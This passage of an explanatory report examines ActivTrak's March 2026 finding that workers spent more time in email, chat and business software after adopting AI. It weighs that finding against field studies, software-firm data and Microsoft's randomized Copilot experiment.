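# Time in email, chat and business software after workers adopt AI: the ActivTrak findings of March 2026

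## What ActivTrak measured and what it reported

In March 2026, ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring work on computers, reported that workers spent more time in email, chat and business software after they began using AI tools such as ChatGPT (ActivTrak, 2026). The company compared the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before they began using AI with their activity in the 180 days after. Time in email rose 104%, time in chat and messaging 145%, and time in business-management software 94%. Time did not fall in any category of application that ActivTrak measured. The company rejected the common assumption that AI makes the workday lighter, writing, "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads."

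ActivTrak also found that the average workday had become 2% shorter. This may not contradict its finding about time in email, chat and business software, because the two results come from different groups of people over different periods. Much of the press coverage wrongly described a single study of 164,000 workers.

### The company and its software

ActivTrak, based in Austin, Texas, said in its press release of 11 March that it has more than 9,500 organisations as customers (ActivTrak, 2026). Its research and advisory division, the Productivity Lab, produced the study. Gabriela Mauch, who heads the Lab, is also the company's chief customer officer.

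ActivTrak has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for measuring what AI does at work. A main theme of its March report is the "AI Measurement Gap", its term for employers adopting AI faster than they have learned to measure its effects. In *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption*, the Lab's manager, Altemus (2026), repeated the email and chat figures and closed by announcing a dashboard of AI adoption and impact for the middle of the year. ActivTrak began selling its AI Insights add-on on 29 May. In *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work*, a page for prospective buyers, the company makes much the same argument as in its research, that most organisations can see AI use but few can tell whether it improves performance. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong. Nor did ActivTrak obviously need them to go up, since a large fall in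 email time would have advertised the product just as well, but it does gain from results that look large and surprising.

The data come from a program, or agent, that an employer installs on each work computer. It registers mouse movements, clicks and key presses in the active window. According to the list of collected data that ActivTrak publishes for customers, the agent uses these to log which application or site is in use, when the user opened it and how long they stayed. Customers have to buy or switch on the collection of window titles and full web addresses, and screenshots require a paid add-on. ActivTrak does not log what people type and does not film them.

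A typical entry is something like "Outlook, 9:04, eleven minutes". It doesn't show whether the worker was negotiating a contract or deleting newsletters, whether a person or a chatbot drafted a reply, or whether the reply was any good. The software measures time in applications, so any statement about workload or the value of the work is an inference from that time.

The time figures also need some interpretation, because people can work without typing and can leave their email open when they aren't working. According to ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time*, the default settings count the first two minutes without input as active use of the last application and the next five as "passive" time in the same application, then stop counting. An inbox left open while someone is away from their desk can therefore add up to seven minutes to the email total. Employers can change these limits.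 ActivTrak's category dashboard adds active and passive time together unless the viewer asks for a breakdown.

### How applications become categories

An activity category is a group of applications and websites whose time ActivTrak adds together. For example, Outlook and Gmail would both count as email. According to ActivTrak's customer help page *Activity Classification*, an automatic system uses anonymised data from other customers to assign categories to more than 90% of recorded activity time. It identifies sites by web address where it can, so Gmail open in Chrome counts as Gmail, not Chrome.

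Employers can override the automatic system by moving an application to another category for the whole company or one team, writing rules for families of web addresses, or creating their own categories. When an employer reclassifies a site by hand, the change applies to both past and future use. Some of the assignments would surprise an outsider. An example in ActivTrak's *Glossary* for its customisable reports puts Jira, a program for tracking tasks and projects, under "Developer".

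This probably matters little for email and for chat and messaging, since most employers will agree about what an email program is. The meaning of "business management" is less clear. ActivTrak doesn't define the term in the March report's glossary or in its help pages on classification. The usual description comes from a Wall Street Journal passage that Newport quotes in *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*: business-management tools are those "such as human-resources or accounting software". But ActivTrak's *Configuration Guide* lists "Accounting" as a separate default category, alongside "Customer Service" and "Chat & Messaging", and also has separate categories for project management, legal work, and banking and finance.

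The Lab may have grouped several default categories under "business management" for the study. Or business management may be a separate category for general business software that doesn't fit the others, in which case the newspaper's examples were loose. Most readers have taken the 94% as a measure of administrative work, which is reasonable but still a guess about what the category contains.

### The before-and-after results

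ActivTrak published the following changes for the 10,584 users, who worked at 376 companies. The right-hand column restates each percentage as a multiple of the earlier time.

| Measure | Change after AI adoption | Time after, as a multiple of time before |
|---|---|---|
| Email | +104% | 2.04 |
| Chat and messaging | +145% | 2.45 |
| Business management | +94% | 1.94 |
| Collaboration time | +5% | 1.05 |
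| Smallest rise in any category | +27% | 1.27 |
| Largest rise in any category | +346% | 4.46 |
| Categories that fell | None | |

A rise of 104% means that the time spent slightly more than doubled, to 2.04 times the earlier total. The same rise could take one person from 30 minutes a day on email to about 61, and another from five minutes to a little over ten.

Collaboration time rose by only 5%, so it can't be one of the categories in the 27% to 346% range. In the March report, ActivTrak defines it as work time in meeting software and in chat and messaging applications combined, and one of those two parts rose by 145%. ActivTrak uses the same definition in its *Insights Data Glossary*, though each employer can change which categories count. In the glossary for customisable reports, however, collaboration hours also include email.

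ActivTrak took the results to mean that AI comes on top of existing work instead of replacing it.

### The shorter workday comes from a different sample

The workday figure comes from ActivTrak's full sample rather than from the 10,584 adopters alone. The sample covers 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations, with more than 443 million hours of activity between January 2023 and December 2025. The organisations range from small firms to large enterprises in more than 23 industries, and all of them monitor their staff with ActivTrak's software.

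In this sample, the average workday fell by nine minutes, or 2%, from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025. ActivTrak defines the workday as the time between the first and last activity on an employee's computer, so it includes lunch and other breaks. An employee who answers one message at seven in the morning and a last one at seven in the evening has a twelve-hour workday by this definition, however much they worked in between.

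Although the workday in this sense got shorter, ActivTrak reported that productive time, meaning time in applications and sites that count as productive, rose 5% to 6 hours 36 minutes a day. The average first activity moved from 8:02 to 7:48 a.m. Together with the shorter workday, this implies that the last activity moved from about 4:55 to about 4:32 p.m.

For the category figures, ActivTrak compared each person's activity before and after they adopted AI. For the workday figure, it compared one calendar year with another across both AI users and non-users. By its count, the share of employees using AI tools rose from 53% to 80% over the period, so a fifth of the sample was still not using them in 2025. The adopters in the before-and-after comparison make up about 6.5% of the full sample. ActivTrak published no workday figure for this group, so the report doesn't show whether their workdays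 changed.

### How press accounts merged the two samples

The press release makes the merging easy to understand. ActivTrak put the 163,638 employees and 443 million hours in the opening paragraph. It reported the rises in email, chat and business management further down, without a sample size, and mentioned the 376 companies and 10,584 users only in a footnote. The report itself is clearer, with the smaller number in the same paragraph as the percentages, and so is ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), a summary on its blog.

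The Wall Street Journal covered the findings on the day of the release, in an article that ActivTrak lists among its press coverage as "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense." Other outlets followed within days, several of them working from the Journal's account. Landymore wrote in *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever*, for the technology site Futurism, that the company had analysed over 164,000 workers and examined their activity 180 days before and after they started using AI. ForkLog's *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption* describes a single study that covered 164,000 employees and 443 million hours and compared the six months before and after adoption. In the magazine Entrepreneur, Small (2026) cited "an analysis of 164,000 workers" as the source for the doubling of email and chat time.

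Newport, who writes about technology and office work, described the study as covering 164,000 workers and praised it for tracking individual AI users for 180 days before and after adoption. Both statements fit part of ActivTrak's work, but together they imply that the before-and-after comparison was about fifteen times its actual size.

Unlike some other accounts, the Fortune article *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) correctly tied the category figures to 10,584 users. However, it described time in applications as time spent on "every job responsibility", which the software does not measure.

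These accounts all give the same percentages but differ on whom the percentages describe. The before-and-after category results cover 10,584 people, which is still a large group by the standards of workplace research. ActivTrak published no such results for the other 153,000 or so employees in the full sample, some of whom never used AI.

### What ActivTrak did not publish

ActivTrak gave the before-and-after comparison one short paragraph, a small panel of figures and a line in the methodology. It left out the following:

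- How many minutes a day people spent in email, chat or business-management software before they adopted AI, or how many they spent afterwards.
- The full list of activity categories. Only three have both a name and a figure.
- Which category rose by 346%, and which by 27%.
- What event or amount of use marks the point of adoption.
- How it averaged the results. It could have pooled everyone's minutes and compared the totals, or worked out a percentage for each person and averaged those.
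- Margins of error, or any other indication of how widely individuals varied.
- Category results for similar workers who did not adopt AI. The company did compare AI users with non-users on focus time, but not on email, chat or business software.
- How it chose the 10,584 users, and when in the three years they adopted AI.
- Whether the category totals include passive time, and whether the Lab standardised categories that individual employers had changed.

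ActivTrak's other figures show how loosely AI "use" can be defined. In March the company counted 80% of employees as AI users, but 57% of those users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, and 9% had used them in only one month. Five months later, *ActivTrak CEO* (Farris, 2026), by the company's chief executive, reported on 120,620 employees at 1,009 organisations between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. It described AI users as "a minority at 43%".

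A stricter threshold for who counts as an AI user seems the likeliest reason for most of the gap, though the employees were also not the same group. It is hard to believe that AI use nearly halved in a few months, especially as Farris also reported that 82% of employees who adopted AI kept using it. In the August study, the Lab sorted people by whether they used AI to look things up (27%), used it for drafting and routine tasks (14%) or had it built into their daily workflows (2%), which together make up the 43%. ActivTrak uses a different rule for the dashboards it now sells, counting standalone AI tools only if the employer has classified them as productive and placed them in an AI category. The company has not said which of these rules, if any, it used to decide when each of the 10,584 became an adopter.

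## The case that AI adds communication and administrative work

In its March report, ActivTrak explained the rises in time spent in email, chat and business software by calling AI "an additional productivity layer, not a substitute for existing work". It wrote that high-performing employees were using AI to do more, instead of doing the same amount more efficiently. Altemus similarly wrote on the company's blog that these employees move faster and take on more work.

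Gabriela Mauch, the head of the Productivity Lab, accepts that AI makes people more efficient, but she told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Landymore quotes, that "the capacity it frees up immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". On this view, a worker who saves half an hour on a report uses it to start another report, which brings its own emails, questions and approvals. In ActivTrak's press release, Mauch described the result as an increase in the "speed and density" of work.

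Mauch's statement goes beyond what ActivTrak measured. Time in applications can't show how long a task takes with and without AI, or whether AI freed any time for people to fill. The March report even states that there is "no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time". This matters to employers because a manager could let people keep some of the time they fill with more work, but only if AI saved that time in the first place.

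By August the company's position had softened. Farris wrote that AI "eliminates repetitive work" for people who regularly use it for drafting and routine tasks. Her example was a sales representative who uses a single prompt to produce a quote from five systems, which replaces the work of compiling the information by hand.

Even if people do fill saved time with more work, it isn't obvious why so much of the extra should land in email, chat and business software. There are several ways it could:

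- Messages become quicker to write, so people send more of them, and someone has to read and answer each one.
- People take on tasks that they would have left to colleagues or not attempted.
- Someone has to check what AI produces and get others to agree to it.
- Faster work creates more handoffs between people and more records to enter.

Researchers have measured the extra checking in software companies and observed people taking on wider jobs at one technology firm. The effects on the number of messages and records are mostly conjecture.

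### Cheaper messages and the rebound in email

Economists use the term "rebound effect" for cases where something takes less money or time to use, and people use so much more of it that they lose some or all of the saving. For example, people with fuel-efficient cars may drive further. With email, the saving is mainly time. Someone who needs twenty minutes to word a project update might send one a month. If a chatbot can draft it in two, she might send one every week and copy in more people.

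The sender gets most of the time savings. Someone updating eight colleagues writes the message once, but all eight have to read it. Some of them will reply, which gives the sender more to read too.

A simple formula shows how strong this effect would have to be to explain ActivTrak's result:

time in email = number of messages × minutes per message

Suppose a worker spends 30 minutes a day on email, handling 20 messages at 1.5 minutes each. If AI cut the time per message by 30%, to 1.05 minutes, the same 20 messages would take 21 minutes. For her email time to rise to 2.04 times its earlier total, as in ActivTrak's results, she would have to handle about 58 messages a day, or 2.9 times as many as before (2.04 ÷ 0.7).

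That is a very large rebound. A 43% rise in messages would already use up all the time AI saved her. For her to handle 2.9 times as many messages, each 1% cut in the time per message would have to bring roughly 3% more messages.

The 30% is only an illustration, and the answer changes a lot with other assumptions:

| Change in minutes per message | Email messages needed, as a multiple of before | Chat messages needed, as a multiple of before |
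|---|---|---|
| 50% less | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 30% less | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| No change | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% more | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The last row is plausible. If AI drafts are longer or vaguer than what people used to write, each message could take more time to deal with, and a much smaller rise in volume would be enough to explain the extra time. But if AI greatly speeds up email, the adopters' message traffic must have roughly tripled within six months, which seems like a lot for an average across thousands of people.

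Records from email and chat servers could settle this. Researchers would need to know how many messages each person sent and received before and after adopting AI, how long they spent writing and reading them, and how the same numbers changed for similar workers without AI. If the rebound explanation is right, adopters should send more messages and spend less time on each. Colleagues who don't use AI should also spend longer reading, because they receive the extra messages too.

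ActivTrak's published results contain no message counts. In an experiment, workers with Microsoft's Copilot assistant replied to as many email threads as workers without it, which is some evidence against a rebound. However, a count of threads answered could miss conversations that workers start, or longer exchanges within a thread.

### Newport's comparison with the arrival of email

Newport thinks earlier office technology had a similar effect. He writes that email was clearly more efficient than fax machines and voicemail, but because messages took almost no effort to send, workers filled their days with back-and-forth messaging. All this activity felt productive, but it hurt most other parts of their jobs. He sees the same pattern in office computers, mobile devices and video calls, which were each supposed to speed up some annoying part of work, but people ended up busier without producing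 more of what mattered.

He fears that AI is now doing this to small, self-contained tasks. People trade ideas with chatbots, polish text over and over, and generate drafts of memos and slides that are often too sloppy to use. He also points to ActivTrak's finding that focused, uninterrupted work fell 9% among AI users but hardly changed among non-users.

The history makes Newport's worry plausible, but it is a weaker explanation for ActivTrak's email figure. Email grew partly because it replaced phone calls, faxes and paper memos. A chatbot isn't a new channel like email, so any extra email after AI adoption must have another source. Time spent going back and forth with a chatbot would count as time in AI tools, not email. By ActivTrak's count, AI tools took up only 0.8% of total hours in 2025, or three to four minutes a day for the average employee, although this may leave out AI features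 built into other programs. Newport writes that it is "not quite clear" why AI has this effect. His best clue is a remark by Aruna Ranganathan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, that AI makes additional tasks "feel easy and accessible".

### The Berkeley field study

Ranganathan's remark comes from a study that she and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student, did at an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, the study ran from April to December 2025, with on-site observation two days a week. ITPro reported that the company offered AI subscriptions to all staff but didn't require anyone to use them.

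Ye described the method in an interview with Counts, who writes for Berkeley's Haas School of Business. She sat in on meetings, watched how people moved between tasks and tools, and held more than 40 interviews across different parts of the company. She asked interviewees to walk her through their work and say what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before AI. She and Ranganathan had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI would increase or reduce work.

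They found that people worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so". Employees began doing tasks that would once have been someone else's job, or that nobody would have tried. Work spread into lunch breaks and evenings because sending a chatbot a prompt takes so little effort. People also did more things at once, for example by leaving an AI agent running while they reviewed code or attended a meeting.

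Few of these additions felt like extra work when people made them. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes the researchers' description of small experiments with AI that "accumulated into a meaningful widening of job scope". Ye told Counts she was most surprised that people talked about momentum and new abilities when describing individual moments with AI, but some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole.

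Ye also said this could reinforce itself, because when people produce more, managers and colleagues come to expect it, and voluntary effort becomes the norm. A software developer commented on Newport's post that AI has made his work easier and that tasks that used to take him a week now take an hour, but he works roughly the same hours because his employer expects them.

This is good evidence that workers can respond to AI by taking on more. Ye observed people at work, and her account explains why employees might not notice their jobs growing. But the study covers a single company, has no comparison group and is still in progress. Part of the before-and-after comparison relies on employees' memories of their work before AI. The staff had chosen to use the tools, and some were clearly excited about them, which may not be true at an insurance company or a hospital.

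The researchers also did not set out to measure time in email or chat, so their findings don't directly show how it changes. A product manager who uses AI to build her own prototype no longer has to message an engineer to ask for one. But if the engineer then has to review the prototype, explain what is wrong with it and agree on who will maintain it, the exchange could easily take longer than the request would have. Which outcome is more common probably depends on how good the AI's work is and how much of it other people have to approve.

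### Checking what AI produces

The best measurements of that extra checking come from software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the activity of engineering teams. They include code changes, calendar events and Jira tasks, and they show when each firm adopted AI coding tools.

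Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, compared firms that had adopted the tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first to remove trends that affect all the firms alike. This method assumes that the two groups would have developed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time firms take to approve new software, including security checks, legal reviews and trials, varies for reasons that have little to do with their growth.

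They looked separately at AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat window, and AI agents, which can complete longer tasks with less supervision. After firms adopted agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews. But the number of completed Jira tasks showed no statistically significant increase, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%.

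Much of the extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that reviewers had become the bottleneck.

They updated the paper in November, with 655 firms and data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports these results for firms that adopted agents:

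| Measure | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed Jira tasks | +13.7% (borderline) |

More pull requests, with more comments on each, would raise the total number of review comments by about 88% (1.357 × 1.386). This is a rough estimate, since averages across firms don't multiply exactly. But it means colleagues wrote far more to each other about AI-assisted code, while finished work rose much less. Woodruff, a software developer, had expected teams to start approving code without reading it properly. He changed his mind after seeing the paper, which found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

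Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a separate study of more than 100,000 developers. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the steps that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like a car and its driver, so a value as low as 0.25 means that extra output from AI adds little without more human work.

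These studies provide the strongest support for the idea that AI creates work for other people, but they are less relevant to ActivTrak's figures. Chen and Stratton found the review bottleneck with agents, whereas employees in ActivTrak's full sample spent 27 times as many hours in ChatGPT as in Cursor, the AI coding tool that ranked second. Most of them were probably asking a chatbot for help rather than handing long tasks to an agent. Comments on code also usually appear on sites such as GitHub, which ActivTrak would be more likely to count as developer tools than as email or chat. Code review would add to email or chat time only if it led to, for instance, email notifications or a message asking a colleague to hurry up.

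Earlier work by Chen and Stratton also gives a reason to doubt that AI pushes people towards coordination in general. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, they classified about 17 million Jira tasks from 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were the kind AI could most easily help with, mainly coding that needs little knowledge of the company. After firms adopted AI assistants, that share rose by one percentage point. These tasks tend to involve less collaboration, so engineers' assigned work had, if anything, moved slightly away from coordination. But people don't usually open a Jira task to answer an email, so the data wouldn't show a rise in everyday messages.

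### More handoffs and more records

The case that AI increases time in business-management software has the least evidence behind it. The argument is that people who finish work faster also create more of the records that go with it. A recruiter who uses AI to screen 60 applicants a week instead of 20 has more profiles to update, more interviews to schedule and more approvals to request. If sales quotes take half as long to write, a team may send twice as many, each requiring an entry in the sales system and perhaps an invoice.

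None of the studies above tested this. The rebound formula applies here too, with records in place of messages. If AI did not change the time per record, the 94% rise would mean people handled almost twice as many records. If AI cut the time per record by 30%, they would have handled about 2.8 times as many. Human-resources and accounting programs generally keep a history of who created or changed an entry, so employers could check the number of records fairly easily.

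AI may also reduce some of this work. Farris's sales representative should spend less time in business software because she no longer has to open five systems to put together a quote. And if finished work in other offices rises as little as it did in Chen and Stratton's software firms, there won't be many more completed jobs to bill or file, so any increase in records would have to come mostly from drafts, requests and revisions.

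### Does this apply outside software companies?

One objection is that programmers are unusual. They have some of the most capable AI tools, and most teams formally require code review before code goes into use, whereas ordinary emails need no approval. The Berkeley company was also a technology firm, so the two main sources of independent evidence for this view both come from technology work.

The objection is right about the size of the effect, since a 56% increase in approval times for software teams is no reason to expect the same increase in an accounts department. But plenty of other office work also has a checking step. Lawyers review contracts, managers approve budgets, and editors read copy. If AI speeds up drafting but a person still has to read every page, a queue can form in much the same way. The argument is weakest for routine messages and notes that nobody needs to approve,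 which may make up a lot of what people do in email and chat.

Broader evidence is less informative. Fortune (2026) cites a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers in ten countries by the software company GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Employees reported saving more than two hours a day with AI, and 60% said they felt pressure to use it to be more productive. If people do save that much and still work full days, they must be spending the time on something, as Mauch argues. However, people often misjudge how much time they save, and these figures don't show whether the time went into email, other work or breaks.

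The bottleneck may also ease as AI gets better at checking. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that researchers expect improved AI to help with the steps that now delay work. So far this has been slow even in software. Woodruff notes that 79.1% of the firms in the November paper had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. One reason may be that reviewers need to know the code, and 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew it. Offices that depend on a few people who know a client or a set of accounts could face the same limit.

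## The case that AI saves time on email and similar work

For most people, email is part of the overhead of the job. An analyst who clears her inbox faster has no particular wish to answer more messages, so she will probably deal with the same ones in less time and return to her analysis. The best evidence comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which reports a large experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Workers with Copilot spent less time on email than workers without it and answered about as many conversations.

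The experiment also extends well beyond technology companies, which supply most of the evidence for the opposing view. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, lists 56 firms by industry, and only three were in technology and software. Banks, insurers, retailers, manufacturers and public bodies also took part. Time spent reading email fell in every industry with separate results.

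The evidence is now old, though. The experiment ended in October 2024, and newer tools have overtaken the version of Copilot that it tested.

### How the experiment worked

Starting in September 2023, Microsoft worked with 66 large firms, which recruited a total of 7,137 workers. Most of the workers were in the United States or Europe, and they seem to have been mainly early or mid-career analysts, project managers and other office professionals. Microsoft was still limiting sales of Copilot to 300 licences per firm. Each firm agreed to hand out at least 50 of these by lottery and to recruit at least two workers for every licence in the lottery.

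The workers who lost the lottery could still use ChatGPT, and a few got Copilot anyway, so the experiment shows what Copilot added in offices that already had some access to AI.

Nobody had to use the new tool. More than 90% of the winners tried it, but the average winner used it in only 41% of the weeks that followed. Usage ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another.

Dillon and colleagues used Microsoft's own activity records, which began at least four months before each firm handed out licences and ran for up to 24 weeks afterwards. Beforehand, workers who would get a licence spent almost the same time on email as those who would not, 11.58 hours a week against 11.73. The researchers compared the two groups within each firm by difference-in-differences, the method that Chen and Stratton used for software firms, but in this study chance decided who got the tool.

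### Less time on email, but as many replies

The table shows weekly averages from before the experiment and Copilot's estimated effects. "Regular use" means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks after the lottery.

| Weekly measure | Before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.65 hours | −1.29 hours | −3.56 hours |
| Email outside usual working hours | 2.19 hours | −0.30 hours | −0.83 hours |
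| Time in long blocks without email | 26.18 hours | +1.44 hours | +3.96 hours |
| Email threads answered | 13.56 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Time in scheduled Teams meetings | 5.22 hours | No significant change | No significant change |
| Time in Word | 1.63 hours | No significant change | No significant change |

Averaged over a five-day week, access to Copilot cut email time by about 15 minutes a day, and regular use cut it by about 43 minutes, or 31%. Email time fell in the first month and stayed lower for the rest of the study, so the drop was not just a novelty effect.

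Regular Copilot users spent 38% less time on email outside the eight hours of the day when they had been most active. Employees in the Berkeley field study, however, let work spread into their evenings. Both findings can be true, because an email log wouldn't show an evening spent building a prototype with AI.

The rebound explanation of ActivTrak's email figure requires email traffic to nearly triple if AI cuts the time per message by 30%. The experiment's result for threads answered is evidence against such a large increase. The margin of error allows a rise of only about 1% among people with access to Copilot, and less than 3% among regular users. Workers with access also opened fewer emails, probably because Copilot summarised some of them. These counts exclude new conversations that workers started, but a near-tripling of traffic should also show up in the replies.

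### From having Copilot to using it

The saving of 1.29 hours is an average over everyone who received a licence, including the 10% who never used Copilot. Dillon and colleagues also wanted to know how Copilot affected regular users. They couldn't simply compare regular users with everyone else, because people who went on to use Copilot more tended to have had more meetings and read fewer emails before the experiment.

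Instead, the researchers used the lottery as an "instrument". An instrument is something that pushes people towards using a tool but has no other connection with the outcome, in this case time on email. The calculation works like this:

1. Winning a licence cut email time by an average of 1.29 hours a week.
2. Winning also made people more likely to become regular users. The published figures imply that it raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points.
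3. If the whole saving came from these extra regular users, each of them must have saved about 3.6 hours (1.29 ÷ 0.36).

The assumption in the third step is doubtful. The median winner used Copilot in 39% of weeks, just short of the threshold for regular use. If people who used it that often saved any time on email, the formula counts their savings as regular users' savings, and 3.56 hours is too high.

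Other versions of the paper suggest that this matters a lot. An earlier version, based on 6,000 workers, put users' saving at 3 hours a week, or 25%. The 2026 update defines users as the 80% of winners who used Copilot in the second half of the trial. They saved about two hours, or 17%, according to a summary by the Microsoft 365 community site Collab365, *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The effect of access was 1.4 hours in both versions, close to the 1.29 hours in the May 2025 paper.

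The saving from access to AI, roughly 11% or 12% of email time, is therefore safer to rely on than the 31% figure, which depends heavily on how the researchers defined regular users.

### How the researchers timed email

Microsoft's records show when people opened messages, but not what they did between messages. Dillon and colleagues therefore grouped the messages into sessions. A session began when someone opened an email and continued until they had gone 15 minutes without opening another. If they closed the last email before the 15 minutes were up, the session ended when they closed it.

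This rule can count a lot of other work as email. If someone opens messages at 9:00, 9:12 and 9:24 and works on a spreadsheet in between, the whole period counts as email. ActivTrak's software would log most of those minutes under the spreadsheet, because it tracks the window in use.

The earlier report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, used a much narrower measure, the time people spent reading messages, which was 2.8 hours a week. Access to Copilot cut it by 12 minutes, or 7%, and using Copilot cut it by 31 minutes, or 18%. Managers saved time mainly by opening fewer messages, while other staff mainly spent less time on each one.

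Reading therefore explains only a small part of the 1.29 hours. Some of the rest must be faster writing, but some could come from people checking their inbox less often, which shortens sessions even if each message takes as long as before. If someone goes from checking every ten minutes to once an hour, her recorded "email time" could fall by several hours a week while she saves only a few minutes of work. She would still benefit from fewer interruptions, but she wouldn't gain several hours for other things. Email time fell on both measures, so at least the direction of the result doesn't depend on the 15-minute rule.

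The researchers define "concentration time" as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any activity in Outlook. This email-free time rose by about as much as email time fell, so the two results are largely the same finding. A block could also contain a meeting or an hour of chat messages, which few people would describe as concentration.

### Why email changed and meetings did not

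Workers used Copilot most in Teams, where it can summarise a meeting and list what people agreed to do, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations.

The first is about how much of each activity people want. People don't want extra email, so when email gets quicker, they finish sooner. But better summaries make meetings more useful, so teams may decide to hold more of them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* describes a customer whose staff used to take turns writing some documents. They now meet to discuss the topic and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript, which saves writing time but adds a meeting.

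The second explanation is that some habits are easier than others to change alone. A worker can reorganise her inbox without asking anyone, but she can't cut a weekly meeting from an hour to half an hour unless her colleagues agree. The researchers favour this explanation. Time in recurring meetings didn't fall, but people with Copilot became very slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves.

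The first explanation may deserve more credit than they give it. In the earlier report, meeting time rose significantly at six firms and fell significantly at about as many. Chance alone would produce only about three such results among 56 firms. If people couldn't change their meetings without a company-wide plan, meeting time should have changed little in either direction. Some firms seem to have used Copilot to meet less and others to meet more, and these changes offset each other in the average.

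Either way, a saving on email doesn't imply a saving on other kinds of communication. For example, Copilot's effect on email is a poor guide to AI's effect on chat. People write both emails and chat messages alone, but colleagues often expect a reply to a chat message within minutes, and a quick exchange of messages can replace a meeting.

### A small trial of an early product

The experiment's main weakness is that so few people had the tool. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot. If AI mostly saves time for senders and takes up more of readers' time, these are the best conditions for a user, because she writes faster but most of the people who write to her don't. She might have much more to read once everyone can produce a polished update in two minutes.

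Dillon and colleagues partly tested whether the savings disappear as AI spreads. They split the sample by how many of each worker's close colleagues had Copilot. Access saved 1.43 hours of email a week in the half with more such colleagues and 1.16 hours in the other half, a difference that was not statistically significant. The savings therefore showed no sign of disappearing as more colleagues had Copilot. But even in the first half, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it, so the experiment can't show what happens when nearly everyone does.

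Many offices are now closer to that point. Nearly 70% of Fortune 500 companies use Copilot, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Expectations may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers between June and August. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more of them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Randomly giving one person in a team an AI assistant is unlikely to change what the boss expects of the whole team.

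The Copilot of 2024 could summarise a thread, flag messages that needed an answer and draft a reply. A more capable assistant might save more time on each message, or it might let people start projects that generate more messages.

Microsoft also had an interest in the result. Its marketing team recruited the firms, and according to the paper's disclosure, Dillon, Jaffe and Immorlica worked for the company. The fourth author, Stanton, is at Harvard Business School. The earlier report's four authors were all at Microsoft. This is a reason for caution, but a lottery leaves less room to choose a flattering comparison, and the researchers published the disappointing result for meetings, where people used Copilot most.

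The experiment's biggest gap as a test of ActivTrak's findings is in what it measured. Its main results table includes nothing on chat or business software, its meeting figure leaves out unscheduled calls, and Microsoft's records don't cover other companies' products, such as their accounting or human-resources programs. The experiment gives good reason to question whether AI doubles email time, but very little reason to doubt the rises in time spent on chat and business-management software.

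### What workers themselves report

Newer evidence comes mostly from surveys, and it fits the Copilot experiment fairly well. In that experiment, people saved time on things they did alone, while their meetings stayed the same. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a November report for the polling company Gallup, Kemp (2026) writes that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, though most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* similarly concludes that the benefits seem to lie in individual tasks more than in how whole workplaces operate.

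*Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, a 2026 study, surveyed scientific and administrative employees twice about Copilot. Both groups rated it as useful on a scale that covered faster work and a lighter workload. The administrators' ratings were already favourable in the first survey and did not change significantly by the second.

The most detailed figures on where the time goes come from South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 for the country's central bank. They first asked workers how many hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time, then asked, for each main task, how AI had changed the hours it took and the amount of work produced.

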